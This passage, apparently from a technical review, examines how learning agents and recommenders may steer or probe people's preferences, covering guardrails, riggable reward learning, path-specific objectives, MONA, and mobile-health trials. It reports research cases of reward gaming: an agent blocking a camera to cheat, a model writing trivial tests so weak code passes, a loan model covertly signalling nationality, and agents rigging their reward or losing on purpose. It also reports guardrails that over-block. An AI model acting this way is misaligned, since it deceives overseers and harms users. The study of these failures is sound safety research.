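Now suppose the system learns exactly how people behave. Those who receive heroin desperately seek more, and those who don't receive it mildly avoid it. The system assumes people always act on what they want. A simple liking or dislike can't explain both behaviours, so it concludes the person has a conditional preference: they strongly want heroin if they are given it and mildly prefer to do without if they are not. Under that preference, forcing heroin on the person scores 2 and leaving them alone scores 1, so the system forces it on them.

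The system's predictions are now perfect, yet it behaves worse than it did when its predictions were less accurate. The error is in its assumption about how behaviour relates to preferences, which no behaviour could contradict because some conditional preference will fit any pattern. A penalty on preference shifts gives no protection either, because the system models the person as having had the same conditional preference all along and so measures a shift of zero.

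A designer can't simply rule out conditional preferences, since many are harmless. For example, someone may want to read the second volume of a novel only after reading the first. This behaviour has the same form as in the heroin case, and as with Bob and the conspiracy content, a designer can't tell from the pattern alone whether the influence was welcome.

The designer could add a rival theory in which heroin overwrites the person's original mild dislike. This theory predicts the same behaviour as the conditional preference, so the evidence never changes the odds between them. If the rival theory has probability p, forcing heroin is worth 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p, and leaving the person alone is worth 1. A system that averages over the two theories therefore forces the drug whenever p is below one third.

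### Judging an action by its most alarming plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose an alternative to averaging. They compare a set of theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote may overrule that member, but if the committee acts on its most pessimistic member's estimate of the harm, it can't underestimate the true risk. Bengio and colleagues remove implausible theories before applying this rule.

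The version for data that depend on the agent's past actions works as follows:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it.
3. For each proposed action, take the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives.
4. Block the action if that figure exceeds a chosen limit.

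Let δ be the chance of failure that the designer will accept. The proposition states that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | theory) among those kept.

The proof relies on the fact that the true theory generates the data. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is therefore at most δ. If α is small enough, the true theory almost always stays on the list, so the highest estimate on the list is at least as high as the true theory's.

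In the heroin case, if the designer counts overwriting a person's preferences as harm, this rule, unlike averaging, stops the system from forcing the drug even when p is very small, provided p is large enough to keep the overwriting theory on the list. The evidence never favours either theory, so the overwriting theory never drops off.

The guarantee requires the true theory to be among those considered. If the designers left it out, its prior probability is zero and no positive α satisfies the condition. For the late-changing user, suppose that harm means a preference shift. A service with only the "stable" and "pliable" hypotheses turns on the bound after 50 harmless showings. With δ at 5 per cent and even priors, α is just under 0.025. "Pliable" returns to the list when its odds reach about 1 to 39, which takes 48 contrary readings. The averaged penalty took 49 readings, so the bound prevents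 only one shift.

If the designers include late change, the bound protects this user only by preventing the agent from ever showing the item. Each of the 100 starting points had a prior of 0.0001, so α must be below 0.000005 for the guarantee to cover late change. At that α, the theory that the shifts start at the next showing stays on the list, and it predicts certain harm. A larger α would let the agent show the item, but the guarantee would no longer cover late change.

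Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds in a game with ten options, each with an unknown average reward. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the game "exploded" and ended, to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps for each setting. The guardrail rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked nearly every option, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. At large values of α, it usually underestimated the risk of options that had a 50 per cent chance of exploding.

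In every game, the agent started with at most 1,024 theories, which it treated as equally likely, and one of them was true. The experiments therefore show the trade-off between safety and usefulness only when the agent's theories include the truth. Explosions were frequent even when the guardrail used the true theory and allowed a 10 per cent risk at each step, because 25 steps at that risk give a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion. Similarly, a limit on the risk of a preference shift at each showing would need to be much lower than the limit the designer wants for each user.

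Blocking also has a lasting drawback, because a blocked action yields no evidence. In the two-type model, the agent starts with a 50 per cent probability that a user is "pliable", and that hypothesis predicts certain harm. The bound therefore blocks the first showing, and the agent never finds out which users are stable. This is a stronger form of the turn-off phenomenon, because planning further ahead no longer makes the agent test. It is partly intentional, since Bengio and colleagues want a guarantee that doesn't depend on potentially harmful exploration. They list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. A recommender might learn this way from human editors' choices, but the editors would then be the ones trying the item on users.

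Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the idea into a system that withholds a prediction if releasing it seems too likely to cause harm. They define safety relative to the Bayesian posterior, which they acknowledge can be wrong because of missing hypotheses, too little data or a bad prior. Their guarantee addresses predictors that acquire harmful goals in training and does not cover honest mistakes due to lack of data. A service that honestly believed its late-changing users were stable would be making this kind of mistake.

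### Noticing that every hypothesis is wrong

Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another, so it doesn't reveal when all of them fit badly. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack consider the objection that their endlessly switching seller would surely notice the bad fit. They reply that every sequence of results has some probability under the seller's hypotheses, so a Bayesian need not reject those hypotheses. They add that their analysis may describe what happens before the seller runs a separate test.

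One such test checks the model's predictions against data it has not used. For the user who shifts at one showing in three, "stable" predicts about 20 "shift" readings in 100, with a standard deviation of 4. The actual number is about 40, which is five standard deviations too many. The test decisively rejects "stable", although the posterior favours it by a trillion to one.

Testing a model on a random sample of held-back data can miss a change in preferences. Suppose the record of the late-changing user contains 50 "no shift" readings followed by 10 "shift" readings. A random fifth of the record would contain about ten "no shift" readings and two "shift" readings, or 83 per cent "no shift". "Stable" predicts 80 per cent, so it passes. If the service holds back the last ten readings instead, all ten are "shift", which has a probability of one in ten million under "stable". Checks for changing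 preferences should therefore follow the order of events.

A service could run this check continuously and pause whenever at least six of a user's last ten readings are "shift". The late-changing user would trigger the pause after six harmful showings instead of 49. For a stable user whose readings are wrong one time in five, the chance of a false alarm in any ten readings is about 0.6 per cent. With a million such users, about 6,400 would lose a harmless item in each round of ten showings, which seems acceptable if the pause is short.

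Prediction checks can't detect an error that never affects the predictions. The heroin system would pass all of them, and so would a service with false beliefs about something it never shows. The simulator, for example, forecast clicks almost perfectly but was wrong about what users would have liked under a random feed. Comparing a model with rivals doesn't always help either. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, a 2021 paper, proves that a wrong model can persist against every possible competitor, including the true one, if it perfectly fits the data produced by acting on it in the long run.

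A designer can also reserve some probability for "none of these", a hypothesis covering whatever the others leave out. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent, gives every reading a probability of one half, and carries the same penalty as "pliable". Each "no shift" reading multiplies its odds against "stable" by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each "shift" reading multiplies them by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. After 50 harmless showings its odds are about one in 800 billion, and it takes 28 contrary readings to raise them past 1 to 9. That is an improvement on 49 readings, but a long run of harmless showings still leaves the hypothesis with very little probability.

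It works much better if the designer never lets its probability fall below 1 per cent, on the grounds that a person's pattern of change may itself change at any time. Three contrary readings are then enough, since they bring the odds to 2.5³/99, or about 1 to 6. However, this causes more false alarms. For a stable user, three wrong readings in a row occur about once every 155 showings, and other unlucky runs would add to that.

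The designer must also decide what the agent does when "none of these" becomes likely. That hypothesis doesn't describe how people change, so the agent can't use it to predict how showing the item again would affect the user. But the agent becomes more uncertain as the hypothesis becomes more likely, and an agent rewarded for gaining information, like the probing cars, could respond to that uncertainty by testing the user more. It is safer to stop showing the item and have a person examine the record.

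## Objectives meant to remove the incentive to steer people

A penalty on preference shifts is only as good as the model used to measure them. Some researchers have therefore tried to design objectives under which the agent gains nothing by steering a person's preferences. Whether these objectives also remove the incentive to probe is a separate question, because an agent can benefit from learning how a person responds even if it gains nothing by changing them.

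### Rewards that an agent learns while acting

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that has to learn its reward function while already acting on it. Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. It is easier to succeed as a banker, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

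A learning process, in their terms, is a rule that gives probabilities to reward functions R once the agent has a complete history h of its actions and observations. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment μ alone settles how likely each reward function is, so that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The history then counts only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. The process is *unriggable* if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with,

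Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy π, from any point in the history onwards. Otherwise it is *riggable*. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. The child's question can be of any kind, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Effect of choosing a parent | Learning process |
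|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | May change the answer but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the answer | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child only discovers a right answer that already exists. If their answers are independent, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the career still depends on whom the child asks, and no fact about the family settles which is right. A child who knows both answers beforehand chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask. The child would ask the mother even if doing so lowered the reward by 1 under either career, because 10 − 1 is still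 more than 1.

Unriggable learning can also go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black according to a coin toss and is rewarded if its own colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards without swapping the colours, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The reward for a white win and the reward for a black win remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable. The program still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

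A recommender could rig its penalty in the same way. Suppose its designer treats the first measurement of a user's type as final, and the recommender can use either clicks or a survey. If it can predict that clicks will indicate "stable" and the survey "pliable", it will use clicks and then show the item in every period. It lowers the penalty by choosing which evidence counts, not by changing the user's preferences.

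The designer can prevent this by naming the measurement in advance. Armstrong and colleagues propose the more general remedy of defining the reward by what would have happened under a fixed policy. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time can write its own. If the reward is instead what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in it. But designers must settle much more beforehand, because a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

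### Learning a fact can still require a test

An agent can learn how sensitive a person is without influencing that sensitivity. In the two-type model, the user's type determines whether the correct reward for a showing is 1 or −9, and the agent cannot change the type, so the readings matter only as evidence. The learning is therefore uninfluenceable, which is the strictest of the definitions, but the agent still tests the user whenever it plans for ten or more periods.

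If exposure also changes the sensitivity, the fixed fact is the longer rule that describes those changes, and the same argument applies to that rule.

The gridworld experiments by Armstrong and colleagues include a case of this. A simulated agent starts one step from some money, which is worth 10 if "banker" is right, and one step from a stethoscope, which is worth 1 if "doctor" is right. Every step costs 0.1. When the parents always agree, going straight to the money has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Visiting the father first takes two extra steps but raises the expected reward to 5.2, because the agent learns which career is right before choosing. The agent therefore makes the detour, even though its learning is uninfluenceable.

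With riggable learning, the agent made poor choices about when to ask the parents. When it knew that the mother would say "banker", it still walked over to ask her and scored 9.5, while an agent that treated her answer as already settled scored 9.9. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and took the money, which scored 4.9 under its own uncertain reward but −0.1 under the correct one. A recommender would have a similar reason never to test for preference shifts if its penalty took full effect only after a test had found one.

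Uninfluenceable learning doesn't stop all steering either, because it protects only the process by which an agent learns its objective. A person's preferences need separate protection. For example, a recommender with a fixed reward for viewing time meets the definition trivially, since it has nothing to learn about its reward, but it can still gain by strengthening a viewer's taste for true crime.

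Causal influence diagrams show the difference between these incentives. They have an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that a diagram allows a control incentive over a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through that variable, to its reward. In a recommender, such a path runs from the episode through the viewer's taste to the viewing time. No arrow leads to the viewer's sensitivity, so the recommender has no control incentive over it. But sensitivity affects taste, so knowing it can help the recommender choose, and the value of information is positive. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), distinguishes changing a variable to control the reward directly from changing it to obtain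 information. An auditor who looked only for control incentives over sensitivity would miss the recommender's reason to test it.

### Scoring actions by the natural course of preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the control incentive over preferences themselves. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers would struggle to specify a reward for it and deliberate action could easily harm it. Political beliefs are one of their examples. The agent chooses its action a as if the delicate part, Z, will develop as it would under a default action ā:

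score(a) = E[U(a, Z(ā))],

where U is the total reward. The rest of the world responds to a in the usual way.

For example, suppose a service earns 1.5 a week by showing a certain viewer comedy. True crime earns 1 in the first week, but the first episode gives the viewer a taste for it, so it earns 2 in each later week. Over ten weeks, true crime earns 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 and comedy earns 15, so an ordinary agent shows true crime and changes the viewer's taste. A path-specific agent treats the viewer's taste as unaffected, so it scores true crime at 10 and shows comedy.

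The paper's example is an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, which makes it worth nothing, so it takes the long way. If the person has fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

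Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that acts at random 10 per cent of the time. It occasionally pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, which raised its average reward to 1.43. With 11 deducted for every push, its average was 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent. So the objective removes the reason to push, but it still lets the agent benefit from an accidental push. Likewise, a recommender that had accidentally strengthened someone's taste for true crime would keep serving that taste and have no reason to restore the old one.

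Farquhar and colleagues then ran a larger test in a simulated news service taken from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and those who get articles they like return more often. Many recommenders learn in parallel, and every ten steps the training replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as something the recommenders were allowed to influence. They ranked the recommenders by how well they would have done with users whose interests had followed their natural course.

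Over 100 runs, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' interests but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and no appreciable effect on loyalty. Even a recommender that picked articles at random changed users' interests, because exposure to a topic raised interest in it. An accurate recommender changed them faster because it showed the same topics more often. In this simulation, good recommendations therefore steered people whether or not the agent had an incentive to do so.

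The method protects people only if such side effects are mild. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability, which here describes the delicate state, not a type of user. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but withstands fumbling. They say it is hard to prove that any real system has this property.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a case where the side effect is unavoidable. Derek longs to be a poet, but he would never become one without encouragement and would hate being one. An assistant that judges his life by the preferences he would naturally have had encourages him to write and keeps him at it. It gains nothing from changing his preferences, but its best plan changes them anyway, and he ends up miserable. Carroll and colleagues add that natural preferences are a restrictive standard, because an assistant that follows them gives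 up on helping people develop better ones.

### Would a path-specific agent still probe?

The following is an inference from the definition, not a result of the paper. If the default action is to show a neutral item, the viewer's natural course is u + d, the current taste plus ordinary drift. Sensitivity θ matters only when the viewer sees an episode, so it doesn't appear in the natural course or affect any score, and the agent has no reason to learn it.

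In the two-type model, the path-specific agent shows the item to everyone in every period, because showing it earns 1 from either type and the score leaves out the preference shift. Over 100 periods, it expects to shift each user 50 times, whereas the agent with an expected penalty tests once and expects to shift each user 0.5 times. The path-specific agent stops probing because it ignores the harm that the probe would measure.

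The result is less obvious if the default is a random feed that includes some true crime. The natural course of the viewer's taste then depends on θ, so the agent could use a better estimate of it. But the agent scores every action as if the viewer's taste still followed its natural course. Under that assumption, a test episode doesn't change the viewer's taste, so the viewer's later behaviour reveals nothing new about θ and the agent gets no credit for the test. A designer could easily lose this protection by calculating the reward from natural preferences while letting the planner predict what it would learn from the viewer's real response.

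The agent does have a reason to learn what the viewer currently likes, because current taste affects every score. It may show a run of unfamiliar items to find out. Its objective doesn't count how these items change the viewer's taste, so it could test current tastes more heavily than an agent penalized for such changes would.

A designer worried about side effects could add a penalty for actual shifts in users' preferences. Sensitivity would then matter again, and an agent that plans ahead would test for it as before. The designer could prevent this testing by also making the agent plan as if it will learn nothing more about θ, like the driving planner that did not probe, but the agent would then withhold the item even from users whose preferences are stable.

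### Forecasting a course that nobody observes

To calculate the score, the designer needs to forecast how preferences would develop under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest approximating this by freezing preferences at their present values, writing down a rule for how they usually change, or simulating them under a trusted policy such as the random recommender from the 2022 penalty method. All three approaches removed the incentive in the news simulation, and simulating a trusted policy did slightly better. The forecast must not depend on the action the agent is considering, or the control incentive would return.

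An inaccurate forecast still removes the control incentive, but it may lead the agent to steer by mistake. In the comedy example, suppose the designer wrongly predicts that the viewer will become keen on true crime next week whatever the agent shows. True crime then scores 1 + 9 × 2 = 19, and the agent shows it. The first episode makes the viewer keen, so the viewer's later behaviour matches the forecast and the service has no sign that anything went wrong.

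Experiments on users can't generally supply the missing score. Farquhar and colleagues point out that no experiment can identify it beyond effects one time step ahead. This happens when an action changes something that affects the reward by two routes, only one of which should count. For instance, an episode may leave a viewer halfway through a true-crime series. The viewer comes back to see the ending, which should count, but being partway through the series also strengthens their taste for true crime, which shouldn't. To separate the two effects, the service would need to observe a viewer who is halfway through the series but whose taste has developed as if they had never started it. The service can assign people to start the series or not, but no one can be in both conditions.

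In a simulation, a designer can run the same viewer twice with the same chance events and combine the results. Real people can't be rerun this way, so the calculation depends on assumptions that trials can't fully check. A larger experiment would reduce statistical noise but wouldn't make those assumptions easier to check.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes deliberately giving a system an incorrect causal model as one way to remove its incentive to influence people. A path-specific objective does this by calculating as if the agent's actions had no effect on preferences, so anyone checking for side effects needs a second model that includes that effect. The same paper warns that the right causal diagram for a given training setup is often ambiguous. For example, a viewer's watch history could count as ordinary state or as part of their taste, and the choice determines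 which influence the agent may benefit from.

### Ignoring later rewards

A simpler way to remove the incentive is to have the agent maximise only its immediate reward. It then has no reason to shift a user's tastes for the sake of later reward, or to give up immediate reward for information that would only help later. The table compares this objective with those discussed so far, for one user of unknown type over 100 periods.

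| Objective | What the agent does | Expected showings that shift the user | Expected earnings before any penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty, planning all 100 periods | Shows the item once, then continues only if the user is stable | 0.5 | 50.5 |
| Path-specific, no penalty | Always shows the item | 50 | 100 |
| Immediate reward only, with expected penalty | Never shows the item | 0 | 0 |
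| Immediate reward only, no penalty | Always shows the item | 50 | 100 |

Short-sightedness therefore stops the test, but it protects the user only when combined with a penalty. The short-sightedness must also be complete, because a two-period horizon was enough to make testing worthwhile when nine users shared a type.

The argument holds only if learning brings no immediate reward. The probing cars and the CURIO chatbots received their bonus for information immediately, so a one-step objective would not remove their incentive to probe. It would also not remove the tutor's incentive to push students towards hands-on work, which brought a reward in the same turn.

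Some influence increases reward immediately, even without a bonus. Suppose a misleading headline yields a reward of 3 today and an honest one yields 2, but the misleading one reduces the reward from disappointed readers' later visits by 2. An agent that considers only today prefers the misleading headline, and one that looks further ahead prefers the honest one. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show that an agent with a short horizon can overlook the long-term harm of influence, and report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They conclude that no horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

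### How training can bring foresight back

An agent trained on immediate rewards may still learn to give them up for later ones. Krueger and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a small game in which an agent can give up 0.5 units of reward now to receive 1 more in the next round. An agent that values only immediate reward should never make this trade. They call an incentive "hidden" if it exists in the environment but the learning algorithm behaves as if it did not.

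Simple learning algorithms almost always passed the test. The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which copies successful learners, as in the news simulation. Learners that gave something up in one round were better off in the next, so the training copied them more often. Selection between learners therefore favoured investment, even though each learner responded only to its present reward. Large populations and frequent copying made such investment more likely.

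Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, also failed in three of five runs, for a reason other than copying. Although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards, the agent ended up investing 80 to 90 per cent of the time in those runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so it often invested just after having invested, and its estimate of the new investment's value included the benefit of the old one.

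In the news simulation, population-based training made recommenders more accurate and made users' interests change faster and further. Above 60 per cent accuracy, these recommenders caused more change than ordinary ones of the same accuracy.

Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the later benefits of its actions would go to another learner. This largely solved the problem in the small tests but not in the news simulation. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tried the method in that simulation, users' interests drifted more slowly at first. The method then made the recommenders more accurate, which eventually led to more drift than before.

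These experiments concern steering, but selection could restore probing in the same way. Suppose a company runs several versions of a short-sighted recommender and keeps the one with the highest total, including penalties, after 100 periods. One version shows the item in the first period and continues only if it detects no shift. In the two-type model, that version averages 45.5 per user, while versions that always withhold the item get 0. The company will therefore keep the version that tests people, even though no version was trained to look ahead. If the company leaves penalties out of the comparison, it will favour versions that steer. A designer who relies on short-sightedness has to check how the company chooses between models as well as how each model learns.

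### Approval in place of foresight

An agent that ignores the future is of little use for tasks that take many steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, let a human or another overseer supply the foresight. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent maximises

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Rewards that the agent actually receives at later steps do not affect the training of the current action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no control incentive over later states or rewards. It keeps one over the present state and the approval itself, so it could still gain by misleading the overseer.

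The MONA paper compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings where an early action can set up an undeserved reward. In one, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward, but its code did better on good tests that it had not written.

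In another experiment, a model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances doubtfully. The MONA model did not use nationality, and its score was about the best possible without it.

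The last setting is a gridworld in which an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two boxes for double the reward, whereas with MONA it pushed in only one. None of these settings includes a person whose preferences can change, so the results support the argument about multi-step incentives but don't measure any effect on users.

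MONA can reduce performance because the agent learns only those long-term strategies that the overseer recognises as good. Farquhar and colleagues say a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn a move like move 37 in a 2016 game by the Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a blunder to experts but proved brilliant. In theory, perfect approval removes this loss, and approval based on an expert's expected future reward makes the agent at least as good as that expert. When approval is noisy, a somewhat longer horizon helps the agent finish its task, but lengthening it further brings back the unwanted strategy. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged that the systems of the time did not need MONA and recommended developing it for more capable ones.

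Good approval is hard to automate. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, revisits the camera gridworld, where the original data show that a neural network with ordinary training cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases and one trained with MONA never did. Heath then replaced the exact approval with approval predicted by simple learned models. In the best run, the agent again never cheated, but it did what its designers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under exact approval. Heath trained for at most about 3,000 steps, against roughly a million in the original, and notes that an agent that nearly always fails has little opportunity to cheat. The result shows how much MONA depends on its overseer, but not whether learned approval is safe.

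The overseer also has to judge an action before seeing its consequences. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions a fixed copy of the model later made, nationality reappeared in the summaries. Similarly, if a recommender's overseer approved of episodes because viewers later watched more, that approval would reward the recommender for strengthening their taste, even though the recommender itself optimized only one step ahead.

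Whether a MONA agent tests people therefore depends on what the overseer approves. In the two-type model, showing the item once has an immediate value of −4. With one user and 100 periods, the expected later benefit of learning the user's type is 49.5. The agent runs the test if the overseer adds that amount to the immediate value, and withholds the item if the overseer adds nothing. With nine users of the same type and two periods, an overseer who counts everyone's later benefit adds 4.5, and the agent tests someone. If the overseer counts only the tested person's later benefit, it adds 0.5 and the agent tests no one.

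## Trials with consent: health apps and chatbots

Medical trials already need approval from an ethics committee before they start and consent from every participant. Under these conditions, researchers have run learning algorithms in phone apps that encourage healthy habits. They have also randomly assigned volunteers to different chatbots to measure how each chatbot changes its users.

### How HeartSteps decides when to send a prompt

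HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short bursts of activity to people who sit for much of the day. In its first trial, 37 adults used it for 42 days, and five times a day the app had a 0.3 probability of sending each of them a suggestion. On average, the suggestions increased the number of steps people took in the next 30 minutes, as *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024) notes.

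The second version was for people with mildly high blood pressure and ran for 90 days. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, describe its algorithm, which learns when a suggestion helps each person. In situation s, the expected gain from sending one is

gain(s) = f(s)ᵀβ.

f(s) is a list of numbers describing the situation, such as where the person is, how much they use the app and how many prompts they have had lately. Each number has a weight in β. The gain is the change in the logarithm of the person's step count over the next 30 minutes.

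The algorithm keeps a separate normal distribution over β for each person and updates it every night with Bayes' rule. The starting distribution comes from the first trial. Features that clearly mattered in that trial start with their estimated weights. Features with no clear effect start at zero with half the usual spread, so they influence decisions only if the person's own data give strong evidence of an effect.

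The algorithm also has to separate the effect of a suggestion from ordinary changes in activity. Its regression uses a − π, where a is 1 if it sent a suggestion and 0 if it did not, and π is the probability with which it chose to send one. In any given situation, a − π averages zero, so a mistake about how much people walk without suggestions doesn't bias the estimated gain, provided the formula for the gain is right. Randomisation therefore separates the effect of exposure from drift in short-term behaviour. However, the gain is measured only over the next half hour, so it doesn't show whether people come to like walking.

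People tire of prompts, and in the first trial the suggestions had less effect the longer someone took part. The algorithm tracks recent prompting with a "dosage" X, which follows

X_next = 0.95X + e,

where e is 1 if the person has had any prompt since the last decision and 0 otherwise. Constant prompting drives X towards 20, and if the prompts stop, X halves in just under three days. From X the algorithm estimates η(X), the future reward it would give up by sending a suggestion now. It then sends the suggestion with probability

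π = min(0.8, max(0.1, P(f(s)ᵀβ > η(X)))).

Without the limits of 0.1 and 0.8, this would be Thompson sampling with an allowance for fatigue, because the gain implied by a β drawn from the posterior would have to exceed η rather than zero.

Suppose the estimated gain is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If η is 0, the gain exceeds η with probability 0.84, which the upper limit reduces to 0.8. If heavy prompting raises η to 0.3, the probability falls to 0.31. If η reaches 0.6, the probability is 0.02, which the lower limit raises to 0.1.

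This algorithm experiments because its draws vary while it is uncertain, and the lower limit keeps it experimenting even after it is sure. Unlike the agent in the two-type model, it never calculates the value of a test.

### What the limits protect

The limits make it possible to analyse the data after the trial. To estimate what a different rule would have achieved, analysts weight each outcome by one over the probability of the action that led to it. A suggestion sent with probability 0.1 counts ten times, but one sent with probability 0.001 would count a thousand times, and that single half hour could dominate the estimate. The limits cap the weight at ten for sending a suggestion and five for sending nothing.

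They also protect against lock-in. Even when the algorithm is certain that suggestions don't help someone, it sends at least one on about 41 per cent of days. If the person's response later improves, the improvement will appear in the data.

The third effect is a minimum and maximum rate of prompting. Ninety days contain 450 decision times, so a participant who is always available can expect between 45 and 360 suggestions. Unlike penalties and caps based on an expected shift, these limits hold even if the algorithm's beliefs about the person are badly wrong. A maximum is also necessary for practical reasons, because too many prompts can burden people, lose their effect and drive them away from the app, as *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes.

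But the limits apply only to probabilities, so at the upper limit all five suggestions still go out on one day in three. The app also sends about one reminder a day to stand up and move, which counts towards the dosage but not towards the limits. The limits don't cap the effect on the person either. Someone who finds every suggestion irritating still gets about 45 of them, because the lower limit prioritizes the analysis and future learning over that person's interests.

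A pilot with eight people showed two problems that the limits did not prevent, because the probability of sending a suggestion stayed within them in both cases. One participant took fewer steps after the suggestions began, and the estimated gain fell below zero. The algorithm was still uncertain, so it kept sending suggestions with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4, which Liao and colleagues considered too high. Another participant responded well at first and began to tire of the suggestions around 10 July, but the probability did not start to fall until 16 July.

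On average, the eight took 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision time than in their first week, when the app sent nothing. Seven of them improved. The pilot had no control group, so the novelty of the app or a change in the weather could explain part of the increase.

The full trials left open whether the algorithm had really adapted to individuals. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) show graphs for two of 91 users for whom it appears to have done so. For one of them, the forecast gain depended strongly on how variable the person's recent activity was. Random sending can produce such patterns by luck, so they propose simulating users for whom the pattern is absent, rerunning the algorithm on them many times, and counting how often the pattern appears anyway.

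### Oralytics: fixing the rules in advance

Oralytics is an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. An electric toothbrush records how well they brush, and twice a day an algorithm decides whether to send a prompt. Seventy-nine patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles took part in the trial for 70 days each between September 2023 and July 2024. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) describes the design.

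The researchers registered the trial beforehand, including the algorithm, and tried to avoid changing anything while it ran. Otherwise nobody else could have known exactly what they had tested. They had already tried a version on ten people, according to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024). The algorithm could update its estimates every Sunday, but its model, its prior and its list of features stayed the same. The researchers also decided in advance what would happen when something broke:

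1. If the app couldn't fetch new decisions, it used the last schedule it had received. Each morning the system prepared a schedule for all of a participant's remaining days.
2. If the system couldn't prepare a schedule, it chose each prompt with probability 0.5.
3. If data were missing or malformed, the system stored them but did not learn from them.

All three were needed. The algorithm's server failed for two days in November, affecting 23 participants, and for two days in January, affecting 24. The stored schedules kept the prompts running.

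The algorithm made only 140 decisions per person, so it learned one set of weights from everybody's data. In simulations based on the trial, this gave an average brushing score of 69.7 seconds, compared with 69.4 when each person had a separate model. The gain is tiny, and pooling also lets one participant's responses affect which prompts others receive.

Trella and colleagues used the check from HeartSteps to see what the algorithm had learned, running 500 simulated trials for each of 16 situations. The algorithm had really learned that a prompt helps in the evening if the person has been brushing poorly, has had few prompts and did not open the app the day before. It had also learned that a prompt does not help in the morning if the person has been brushing well, has had more prompts and did open the app. In a third situation, a morning after poor brushing, its estimate had risen steadily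 in favour of prompting, but the simulations produced the same rise when prompts had no effect, so the rise alone was not evidence that prompting helped.

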